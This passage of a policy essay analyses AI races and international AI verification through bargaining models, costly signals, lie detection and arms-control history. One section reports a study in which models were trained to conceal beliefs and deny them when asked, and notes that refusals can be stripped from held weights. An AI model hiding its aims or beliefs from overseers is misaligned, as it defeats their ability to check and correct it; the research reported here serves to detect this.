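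Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is never more dangerous when developers know no one's capabilities, including their own, than when each knows only its own. Making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when leads are highly decisive. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities ranging up to 1.44, the change comes when *m*, which measures how decisive a lead is, reaches about 6. At that value, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. When luck matters more than that, publicity makes the race safer, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the harm done when others learn that they are close. The danger also grows if the eventual loser can cause a disaster during the race, as an AI developer that finishes second presumably could.

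Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with historical races. In 1957, the Soviet Union demonstrated its progress by launching Sputnik, and the United States, only slightly behind, hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race. The Soviet Union also boasted about its long-range missiles without proving that it had them, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By the time the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers think the build-up might not have happened if the Soviets had been able to back up their claims. But the Soviets had few missiles to show, and the Americans would have learned from an honest count that they were ahead.

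The atomic bomb is their example of what happens when shared ignorance ends. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on the project. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which alone would explain much of the change. More information about the rival could also have slowed this race, since Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

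In the models behind these results, each side chooses only how careful to be and cannot sign an agreement, so the models describe what a verdict might do if no deal follows. They also assume that rivals either have or lack information from the start. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) more realistically assumes that a company's internal capabilities become visible to others only after a delay, when it deploys them. A verifier would shorten that delay. If two hostile developers may be nearly level and a small lead decides the outcome, it would be safer for them to agree on terms for each possible verdict first and let the verifier report only after both have signed.

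## Resolve and intentions, which inspection does not reach

Rivals can use a verdict on their strength to judge how a conflict between them would probably end, but not whether either side would go through with one. That depends on resolve, the willingness to bear losses in a conflict. A verifier can't count or test resolve because it concerns a situation that has not yet come about.

Some components of resolve leave records. An auditor could work out how much debt a developer has taken on to keep racing, or how much revenue it would lose by stopping. But an auditor can't work out how much the people in charge mind those losses, and those people may not know themselves. A government finds out how many years of expensive racing its voters will tolerate only once they have lived through some. Resolve can also change after an inspection. Models of signalling usually assume that a state's hidden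 characteristics stay fixed, but Patell and Guest describe a "type shift", in which those characteristics change because officials leave office or change their minds.

### Bluffing when strength is already known

Suppose a verifier has established beyond doubt that the laggard would win a conflict 45% of the time. The prize is still worth 100 and conflict still costs the leader 10, so conflict is worth 45 to the leader (55 minus 10). The leader does not know what conflict would cost the laggard. It would cost a resolute laggard 5, so that laggard would accept 40. It would cost an irresolute one 25, so that laggard would accept 20. The leader puts the chance that the laggard is resolute at 0.4.

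| Leader offers | If the laggard is irresolute (chance 0.6) | If the laggard is resolute (chance 0.4) | Leader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Accepts; leader keeps 80 | Refuses; conflict is worth 45 to the leader | 66 |
| 40 | Accepts; leader keeps 60 | Accepts; leader keeps 60 | 60 |

The leader offers 20, and conflict follows 40% of the time, as often as in the original example, where the laggard's strength was secret and everyone knew the costs. A laggard can no longer gain by exaggerating its strength, but an irresolute one would gain 20 by pretending to be resolute. The leader would offer enough to satisfy a resolute laggard only if it put the chance of facing one above about 57%.

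Shared ignorance would prevent conflict here too, because a laggard unsure of its own resolve would accept 28. But if it discovered after signing that it was resolute, it would expect 40 from conflict and want to get out of the deal.

A 55/45 split, matching the verified odds, would again be better than conflict for everyone, but the leader earns more by gambling. Fey and Ramsay proved more generally that when both sides know the odds and only the costs are in doubt, a resolute country can expect to do better than an irresolute one only if the bargaining carries some risk of war. In the example, the low offer leaves a resolute laggard with 40 and an irresolute one with 20, and that difference comes with a 40% chance of conflict.

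Fey and Ramsay's historical case is Britain's uncertainty about Hitler's aims in the 1930s. The Foreign Office was already relatively well informed about German armaments, and better inspection of German factories would not have shown how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Egypt and Syria were instead uncertain about Israel's strength. They knew that Israel would defend itself, but not how well it would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. A verifier could in principle have helped with that.

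### Signals that cost something

A side that can't prove its resolve can fall back on the costly signals mentioned earlier, such as mobilising troops or making public promises. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) divides these signals into two kinds. Mobilising troops sinks costs, because the money is gone whatever happens next. A public promise ties a leader's hands, because citizens would punish the leader for breaking it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal.

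Sunk costs do not work in the resolve example, however. Suppose the leader would give 50 to a laggard it believed was resolute. A resolute laggard expects 40 from conflict, so it would gain 10 by convincing the leader. An irresolute laggard expects only 20, so it would gain 30, and it would therefore match any sum a resolute one was willing to spend on the signal. Sunk costs are more informative where the side that cares most also gains most from being believed, as when a state tries to deter an attack on something it values highly.

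Tying hands does work in the example, though it doesn't reveal the laggard's type. According to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed the idea in the 1950s as a way for states to make their commitments credible. Suppose the laggard's government publicly vows to accept no less than 40, and would lose 15 in standing at home if it broke the vow. An irresolute laggard now needs at least 35 to give way, which is the 20 it expects from conflict plus the 15. If the leader offered 35, a resolute laggard would still refuse, and the leader would average 57. The leader does better by offering 40 and keeping 60. Every laggard therefore makes the vow, which gives an irresolute one a reason to act like a resolute one, and the leader still can't tell which type it faces.

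This is dangerous if both sides do it. If the leader had also promised its own public to concede no more than 30, and would lose 25 by breaking that promise, it would rather fight than offer enough for the laggard to accept. Conflict would then be certain, even if the laggard were irresolute.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two types of cost. Installment costs fall due later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. A state pays reducible costs at once but can recover some of the money if it keeps its word. In 2023, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggested what all four types might look like in AI policy.

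| Type of cost | When the state pays | Examples in AI policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Test facilities; registration and licensing of algorithms | An insincere state may be just as willing to pay |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public promises to test models; votes in international bodies | Voters may forgive a broken promise to a rival |
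| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres | The state may stop paying |
| Reducible | Now, with some of it recoverable | More interpretable models; work on common standards | Governments have little experience of using it this way |

Most of these examples cost little compared with the race itself. In a series of experiments, Quek found that reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, but sunk, tied-hands and installment costs did so only when they were high. A low cost of any of those three types did no better than a statement that cost nothing. If governments judge signals as Quek's participants did, a registration scheme for algorithms would do little to persuade a rival.

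Patell and Guest describe a larger reducible cost. The United States could house a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its commitments, the host could seize or destroy them. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a country with very powerful AI might be able to take the chips back by force.

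CSET also warns that signals get misread. A government and the companies based in its country may send contradictory signals, and foreign officials may lack the context to interpret them.

### Reassuring a rival

The leader may also need to convey that it will not exploit its position once the laggard has agreed to hold back. Sunk costs are again a poor way to do this. Patell and Guest consider a country that is about to gain overwhelming power and wants to talk its rivals out of attacking first. Both a restrained country and an aggressive one would gain by avoiding the war, but the aggressive one would also gain the chance to dominate everyone afterwards, so it would accept at least as large a sunk cost to look restrained. A penalty for breaking the promise could deter the aggressive country, but only if the penalty exceeded everything it could win by domination, and a breakthrough might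 make any penalty seem small.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed that a friendly state can distinguish itself from a hostile one by taking a cooperative step that exposes it to some exploitation. The step has to be small enough that a friendly state will risk it and large enough that a hostile one would rather take advantage of the other side now than wait. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted deep cuts in missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan and reduced its forces in Eastern Europe. Western governments that had distrusted Soviet promises found these steps hard to explain as a trick.

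The following payoffs show how this could work between two AI developers. A friendly developer has the Stag Hunt preferences described earlier, and a hostile developer has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma player.

| Outcome | Worth to a friendly developer | Worth to a hostile developer |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 2 |
| It races while its rival holds back | 2 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
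| It holds back while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each developer thinks there is only a 30% chance that the other is friendly. Even if every friendly rival would hold back, a friendly developer's average payoff is 0.9 from holding back and 1.3 from racing. So both race, even if both are friendly.

Now suppose the developers divide the agreement into two equal stages, and a friendly developer continues to the second only if its rival held back in the first. A hostile developer averages 1.3 over the two stages if it races immediately and 1.1 if it pretends to be friendly in the first stage and cheats in the second, so it races immediately and reveals that it is hostile. A friendly developer averages 1.25 by holding back in the first stage and 1.15 by racing, so it holds back. Two friendly developers can therefore identify each other and continue to the second stage.

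With these numbers, the first stage must account for between 37.5% and 60% of what is at stake. If it accounted for only 10%, a hostile developer would average 1.5 by pretending and 1.06 by racing immediately, so it would pretend and pass the test. This is a serious problem in AI, where much of the prize may go to whoever is ahead at the end. A six-month pause on one type of training run would reveal little about the intentions of a developer that expected the decisive period to come two years later.

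An AI verifier can help with this process without reading anyone's intentions. A cooperative step reassures a rival only if the rival can see that it is real, and records can show whether a developer has idled a cluster or cancelled a training run.

### Lie detection on leaders

A more direct approach would be to ask a head of government whether the country will fight, or whether it means to keep a treaty, and have an AI system judge whether the answer is truthful. In the resolve example, if the detector were equally accurate with both types of laggard, the leader would raise its offer only if the detector were right more than two thirds of the time.

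Most published detectors do worse than that. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four language models 700 statements, about half of them lies, including hotel reviews, court testimony and denials of cheating in a trivia game. The models were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people usually are. Giving them academic theories of deception made little difference to their accuracy but greatly changed how often they judged statements to be true, which was 32% of the time with one theory and 88% with another. None of the four was among the strongest models available by then, so newer ones may do better.

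Video and sound help a little. The system in *DeceptionX* (2026) was right between 61% and 70% of the time on recordings from collections it had trained on, but averaged only 57% on recordings from an unfamiliar collection. Recordings of a rival's head of government would also be unfamiliar. In the experiment reported in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, an algorithm that judged written statements was right 67% of the time, while unaided people were right 46%, no better than chance.

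The best result comes from the pseudonymous blogger Philosophy bear (2026), whose *Lie detection and language models* reports accuracy of up to 94% when a language model had enough information. The test used a collection in which 80 people spoke, truthfully or not, about somebody they liked and somebody they disliked. *DeceptionX* scored 61% on the same collection, so accuracy seems to depend heavily on the information the detector has.

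| Detector | Accuracy | Conflict in the resolve example |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% |
| Four language models reading statements | 55% | 40% |
| Video and sound, unfamiliar recordings | 57% | 40% |
| Algorithm reading statements | 67% | 13% |
| Video and sound, best result on familiar recordings | 70% | 12% |
| Language model with enough information | 94% | 2% |

The result in the last row would be remarkable if it carried over to diplomacy. Most heads of government have given years of speeches and interviews, but checking a detector requires knowing which of their statements were lies, and we know this reliably for few of them. The people in these tests were also mostly talking about matters of little consequence, with no staff to rehearse them and no chance to practise against the detector.

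Governments might also trust a detector more than its accuracy justifies. In the accusation experiment, participants who chose to see the algorithm's verdict accused 85% of the people it flagged and 6% of those it cleared, although it was wrong a third of the time. Participants who had no algorithm accused only 19% of people.

The Pentagon's plans show that AI lie detection is still unsettled. *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l'IA* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in September that the agency responsible for American security clearances wanted $30.3 million over five years to add AI and contactless sensors to its polygraphs. Congress had not yet approved the money, and researchers doubted that measuring more bodily signals would catch more lies. Critics quoted a month later in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) argued that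 reading minds from voices and faces has no scientific backing and would compound errors. The Pentagon can require its own staff to take the test, but a foreign leader could decline. Honest leaders would also have good reasons to decline, so a refusal would reveal little.

Even a perfect lie detector would only establish that speakers believed what they were saying. A government can send an envoy who doesn't know the truth. The American government misled Adlai Stevenson, its ambassador to the United Nations, who then denied in April 1961 that the United States was behind air raids on Cuba. A president can also be sincere about a future decision and still decide differently. Lie detection would be more useful for questions about the past, such as whether an official knows of an undeclared data centre.

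### Inspecting what a model has been told to do

An AI system's instructions are easier to inspect than a politician's intentions. A model specification is a document that describes how developers want a model to behave, and a verifier could confirm what it contains. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American systems, hoping that the systems would then refuse to help destroy another state. *Treaty-Following AI* explores the related idea of states using treaty-following AI agents to make commitments and assure each other that they are complying.

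A rival that confirms a sentence is in a specification still needs to know that the developer trained the model on that specification and that the training worked. Training sometimes fails, and users regularly get models to do things their developers have tried to prevent. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply remove its refusals. So the verifier would have to check that the version in use is the one it examined, and that the developer has no other version without the restriction.

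Asking the model what it is trying to do and checking whether it is lying might make these steps unnecessary. Researchers can measure a model's internal activity and question copies of it thousands of times, which no leader would allow. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this approach by comparing four lie detectors. One reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers, two measure its internal activity, and one uses the probabilities it assigns to its answers. The researchers first instructed 31 models to lie, and all four detectors worked better on more capable models.

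Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to conceal something. One believed that its user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The three detectors that do not read a model's reasoning scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on models instructed to lie. The detector that reads the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had deliberately built models whose reasoning revealed what they were concealing. The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. The detectors may still be useful as one source of evidence among several, but they are not enough on their own for a treaty partner that wants to know whether a rival's model has a hidden aim.

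Today's model will also help to build its successor. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system refuses to help build a successor that lacks the same restriction. They doubt that anyone could make this reliable over many generations, and it could lock in mistaken aims that developers need to be able to correct.

A verifier could confirm that a head of government has signed an order halting large training runs and that the order has reached the data centres, but not that it will still be in force next month, since the same person could withdraw it. Patell and Guest propose public procedures for changing a specification, with audits if anyone removes a guarantee. Suppose such a procedure required six months' notice, and a rival needed three months to restart its own programme. If the verifier then confirmed each week that nobody had given notice or altered the model, the rival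 could keep its programme paused without having to judge anyone's motives. A government could still ignore the notice period. The rival would know within a week if this happened on the inspected systems, but the government could also switch to a system that the verifier had never seen.

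## How much access a deal needs and how much a side can afford

A rival that worries about systems the verifier has never seen will ask to inspect more places, and inspectors will then also learn more about things the agreement does not cover. This is the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance may also expose weaknesses that the other side can exploit.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. Other theories mostly attribute the rarity of such limits to the fear that a rival will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find that explanation incomplete because a state that isn't building weapons can prove it by letting inspectors in, although inspections could not prove its resolve. They wanted to explain why states so often refuse inspections.

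### A deal that one side could break in secret

In their model, one state (the monitor) worries that another (the monitored side) will arm. For AI rivals, arming could mean a secret training run that breaks a cap. The two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, and each period goes as follows:

1. The monitor either starts a conflict, which could be a war, a limited strike or a counter-build-up, or offers a division of that period's benefit.
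2. The monitored side decides whether to admit inspectors and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides in secret whether to try to arm. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ.
4. If the attempt succeeds, everyone sees the new weapons, and the monitored side can demand better terms from then on. If it fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ, which is higher with inspectors than without.

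Both sides value a benefit in the next period at δ times the same benefit now. Suppose δ is 0.95, so the whole stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. Conflict is worth 13 to the monitor and 5 to the monitored side, so it destroys 2 of the 20. An attempt to arm lowers the monitored side's payoff by 0.2 and succeeds 10% of the time. Once that side has armed, conflict is worth 15 to it.

Without a deal, the monitored side will try to arm. The attempt reduces its payoff by only 0.2 and gives it a 10% chance of gaining 10 in the next period, which is worth 0.95 today. If the monitor tolerated this, its payoff would average about 10, even if it conceded nothing until the other side had armed. It therefore prefers conflict, which gives it 13 and the monitored side 5.

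A deal could save the 2 that conflict destroys. The monitor offers better terms for as long as it sees no attempt to arm, and both sides go back to conflict if it catches one. Such a deal can work without inspectors if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *P*).

Here *S* is the surplus the deal saves, *W* is what conflict is worth to the monitored side once it has armed, and *P* is what it gets if the monitor catches it. The left side of the inequality, the surplus multiplied by the chance that cheating ends the deal, is 0.19 + 1.71τ in the example. The right side, the temptation to cheat, is 0.75. The deal therefore needs a detection chance τ of at least 33% per period.

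Arming usually takes several attempts, so even with a 33% chance of detection each time, a side that kept trying would succeed before the monitor caught it only about a quarter of the time. If satellites, spies and newspapers give the monitor that chance, nobody has to admit inspectors.

### What inspectors learn on the side

If outside observation gives a detection chance below 33%, the monitored side can raise it by admitting inspectors. But what the inspectors learn may also help the monitor fight, in which case the deal has to meet two conditions.

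The first is the same inequality with new values for *S* and *P*. The monitor now expects more from conflict, so it must get more from the deal, and less surplus is left to reward the monitored side for complying. The second condition exists because the monitored side can also expel the inspectors and arm openly:

1 + δ*M* − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*C*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

*M* is the monitor's conflict value while inspectors are in place. *C*, which is 5 here, is what the monitored side gets if it has expelled them and its first attempt to arm fails. With these numbers, the monitored side needs at least 5.8 from the deal, or it would rather expel the inspectors. That leaves at most 14.2 for the monitor. If inspections raise *M* above 14.2, no terms will satisfy both sides.

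| Monitor's conflict value with inspectors | Surplus from the deal | Detection chance needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (nothing leaks) | 2 | 33% |
| 13.5 | 1.5 | 47% |
| 14 | 1 | 77% |
| Above 14.2 | Below 0.8 | No deal is possible |

The table is based on the assumption that leaks help the monitor without making conflict worse for the monitored side. If the monitored side lost as much as the monitor gained, it would have more to lose by getting caught, and a conflict value of 14 would require a detection chance of only 38%. The ceiling would stay at 14.2 because the monitored side could still expel the inspectors.

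Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections reveal nothing of military use, the two sides will always make a deal, and the inspections never have to be perfect. An AI verifier that worked as designed and released only a verdict on compliance would create this situation. Coe and Vaynman stress that the result holds even when arming would bring a decisive new capability and the monitoring side could respond only slowly. If monitoring is perfect, a side whose rival cheats is no worse off than without a deal, and if nobody cheats, both sides avoid the losses of conflict.

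Coe and Vaynman's proof depends on each period being so short that a single attempt to arm is unlikely to succeed, which might not hold for AI. In the example, if an attempt succeeded more than 22% of the time, no deal would hold even if detection were certain and nothing leaked. A verifier therefore has to report often, and the monitor has to be able to respond just as often. They also assume that the monitor never suspects a side that has complied. A few false alarms would make little difference, but many would make a deal harder, because a side that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply.

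Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that reveals only whether a state is complying. They warn that the monitor might favour one side and not report that side's cheating, or that a rival's spies might infiltrate it, as American intelligence reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. Erasing an AI verifier after each inspection would leave spies less to steal, but it would not prevent bias.

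### Battleships, missiles and underground tests

The naval treaties that the great powers signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another". The same governments could not agree to limit armies or aircraft. A factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, so each side would have needed inspectors inside the others' factories.

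Inspections of that kind were technically possible. The victors of the First World War had imposed them on Germany, and even the French admitted that they worked. But Britain would not accept them at home, because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it was relying on other countries not knowing. Inspectors would have discovered the shortage, which the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States also worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

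Both governments were hiding weakness rather than forbidden weapons. A verifier that reported only whether Britain had exceeded an aircraft limit would have answered part of the Admiralty's objection, but one that reported the actual number would not have.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to negotiate a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964, but in 1972 they agreed on limits in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, credit a change in the missiles. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962, but the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for weapons and for space flight. By the early 1970s, they kept their missiles in hardened silos and launched their larger space rockets from well-known sites above ground,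 so analysts could easily tell the two apart.

Both explanations may be right, since a difference between two rockets helps only an observer who can see it. But they suggest different remedies for AI. If satellites mattered more, rivals should improve surveillance, whereas if the differences between missiles mattered more, rivals should try to make forbidden activity look different from permitted activity.

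A deal without inspectors can still require some cooperation. In the missile defence treaty that came out of SALT I, each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other means of watching from a distance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) borrows this language for a draft AI treaty led by the United States and China.

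Nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight (Uppsala University, 2026). Some of these presumably cover things that outsiders can easily see, like battleships, but others may be promises that nobody can check, so the figure doesn't show how often watching from outside is enough.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) needed inspectors because the missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night and escape satellites. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants that held secrets about stealth technology and radar.

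In the second round, they asked for access to only one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of other missiles. According to the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors then spent about two decades outside a Russian missile factory. They x-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah.

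This is the closest precedent for an AI verifier that releases only a verdict. The negotiators knew that the Soviets could hide some violations from such a system, and accepted that risk to protect their own secrets. In the worked example, an inspection that caught 50% of attempts and raised the monitor's conflict value to 13.2 would support a deal, because the deal would only need it to catch 38% of attempts. An inspection that caught 95% but raised the conflict value to 14.5 would not support one.

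The sensor was only part of the reason for the treaty. Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence, which would be embarrassing but hardly dangerous to reveal. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman also argues that rivals who expect each other to cheat become willing to try a closely monitored deal when political upheaval makes them less sure that the other side will cheat. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was still fairly new in office, and the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened President Reagan. If she is right, a working verifier could go unused for years until politics in one of the countries changed.

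The negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests show how hard it can be to agree on how much access is enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that by early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year, while Washington was asking for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites, where they could also spy. The two sides also disagreed on other points, including inspection procedures, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

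In Daley's account, both numbers reflected how much doubt each government was prepared to accept, rather than a technical calculation. Opponents of the ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. But how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each camp chose the assumptions that suited it.

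Coe and Vaynman's model allows for such disagreements because its inputs are judgements. An adviser who thought conflict was worth 13.5 to the monitor instead of 13 would demand a detection chance of 47% instead of 33%, even if inspectors learned nothing beyond whether the treaty was being kept. Two advisers could therefore agree about what every instrument can detect and still disagree about whether a treaty was verifiable.

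### Why AI may be harder than missiles

Vaynman and Volpe studied which of 24 weapons technologies states had managed to limit. They classified each technology by how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how many uses it has. A monitor needs closer access to detect cheating when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access reveals more unrelated information when the technology is widely used.

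| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: limits that rely on intelligence or restrict inspectors |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

They call the bottom right cell the dead zone. Their main example is the failure to ban anti-satellite weapons. During talks in 1978, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. A 1984 Reagan administration report concluded that inspections could reveal so much about American satellites that the risk might be unacceptable.

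Nuclear technology is just as ambiguous, since the same plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb. But nuclear plants are usually separate from other military activities. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use international inspectors for industrial espionage in the nuclear industry, but they mentioned no wider danger to their armed forces. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

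Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems look alike from outside, and both armed forces and companies are adopting AI for many purposes. In their essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they reject proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but inspectors of an AI model would probably have to see its algorithms, training data and the plans for using it.

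They propose instead that leading states and companies form "AI cartels" to set standards that keep military AI recognisable. Members might, for example, run it on separate hardware and isolated networks, or build in markers that civilian systems lack. This would apply their lesson from the missile silos. But a state planning to cheat could leave the markers out.

Vaynman and Volpe's prediction is an extrapolation from limited evidence. Only five technologies in their data fall into the dead zone. The data also leave out technologies that merely improve other weapons, because states had little to gain from limiting them. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as this kind of technology.

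The prediction also applies mainly to limits on military AI. A cap on all training runs above a certain size would cover both military and civilian runs, so there would be no need to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the great powers between the world wars, which could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Outsiders could have checked such a ban without inspections, but it would have meant giving up the civilian benefits of cars and lorries. A cap on only the largest training runs would mean giving up less, though possibly still too much for companies that depend on having the best model.

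A cap would not solve the problem that AI has many uses. A data centre that trains a commercial model may also be used by the intelligence services, and a monitor that studied its records could learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

### Separating compliance from secrets

The best reply to Vaynman and Volpe is that they assume a monitor must see the secrets to check compliance. If an AI verifier removed that need, AI could be as widely used as motor vehicles and still be safe to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides could check complex properties of a model this way, but says this depends on favourable advances in AI.

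Others are cautiously optimistic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) analyses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Harack, drawing on a report on international AI verification, argued in Lawfare in April 2026 that verification is possible but not trivial. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear arms control had decades to refine its methods, whereas policymakers have focused intensely on large-scale AI only since 2023.

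The hardware is not ready to verify a whole training run. Some AI chips can process data in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read, and can issue a signed statement of which program ran there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded in April that this technology suited limited tasks on a single chip better than frontier training, which spreads the work over many thousands of chips. Nvidia had said that a later generation would extend the protection to larger groups of chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival states could quickly fit to existing data centres.

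MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that was meant to run Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, entirely on published code. That proved to be too much work, so some proprietary code stayed in the system, and outsiders could not inspect all of it. Google's own services also signed and checked the statement of what had run. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, knew about the proprietary code and accepted it, but a rival government probably wouldn't. The estimated computing overhead was less than 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

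Even a perfect verifier would protect secrets only at the sites it examined. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders can usually find a data centre equivalent to at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips if nobody tries to hide it. If a state does try, outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips.

A side that cheats will do so where the monitor is least likely to catch it. Suppose the verifier catches every violation at declared data centres, but the monitor has only a 20% chance per period of noticing a secret data centre. The deal needs a 33% chance of detection, so it fails even though the verifier leaks nothing. To do better, the monitor would have to search undeclared places, possibly including military bases, where it would again face the trade-off between detecting violations and exposing secrets.

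Under the nuclear deal that Iran made with the United States and other powers in 2015, inspectors had wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but did not monitor the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman think that easy access to those bases might have given the Americans targets for a future attack, and that a deal with perfect transparency might therefore have been impossible.

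### When better analysis makes a deal harder

Daley thinks better technology could make this trade-off worse. Software that is better at detecting a forbidden training run is also better at inferring other facts from the same records. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might show how reliable the country's computing is. A rival could combine even a narrow report with satellite pictures, job advertisements and data on power consumption to help guess when the next model will be ready.

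Suppose inspections give the monitor a 50% chance of detecting an attempt and raise its conflict value to 13.5. The deal needs a 47% chance of detection, so it holds. Then new software improves detection to 70% but also extracts more information from the records, which raises the monitor's conflict value to 14. The deal now needs 77% and collapses, even though the monitor is better at catching cheats. If detection had improved to 80%, the deal would have survived. Whether the deal survives depends on which effect grows faster, and Daley does not try to measure either.

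Daley expects fear of spying and demands for proof to reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying.

Limiting each verdict to one word would slow the disclosure of private information only if the treaty also controlled the questions. Suppose the monitor could ask whether the other side's computing power was above a threshold, and could choose a new threshold each time. Each answer could halve the range of possible values, so ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. If the threshold never changed and everyone expected the answer to be "compliant", each answer would reveal almost nothing.

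Reports that explain the verdict are riskier than those that only state it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses a formal model of AI systems that examine each other's claims, and finds that the record of an exchange can reveal more and more of a secret even if every statement in it is accurate. An exchange that ends early can also reveal information. Leaving out the explanation avoids this but gives the monitor less basis for judging whether the verdict is right.

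Daley wants treaties to require what he calls filterability, meaning that the inspected side can check for itself what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on the inspectors' promise to ignore unrelated information. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but cautions that it does not show that a whole treaty system could withstand a hostile state. He regards some leakage as unavoidable. The inspected side also has to consider what a rival might infer years later by running better software on stored reports.

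Daley recommends that rivals start testing before they negotiate. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing methods to detect nuclear explosions, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests adopted many of their ideas. AI is moving too fast for that timetable, so he proposes short rounds of tests, possibly unofficial at first, to find out what each monitoring system can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Negotiators could then work with measured values for detection and leakage, although each government would still have to judge for itself how bad a conflict would be.

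## What the leader and the laggard each stand to gain or lose

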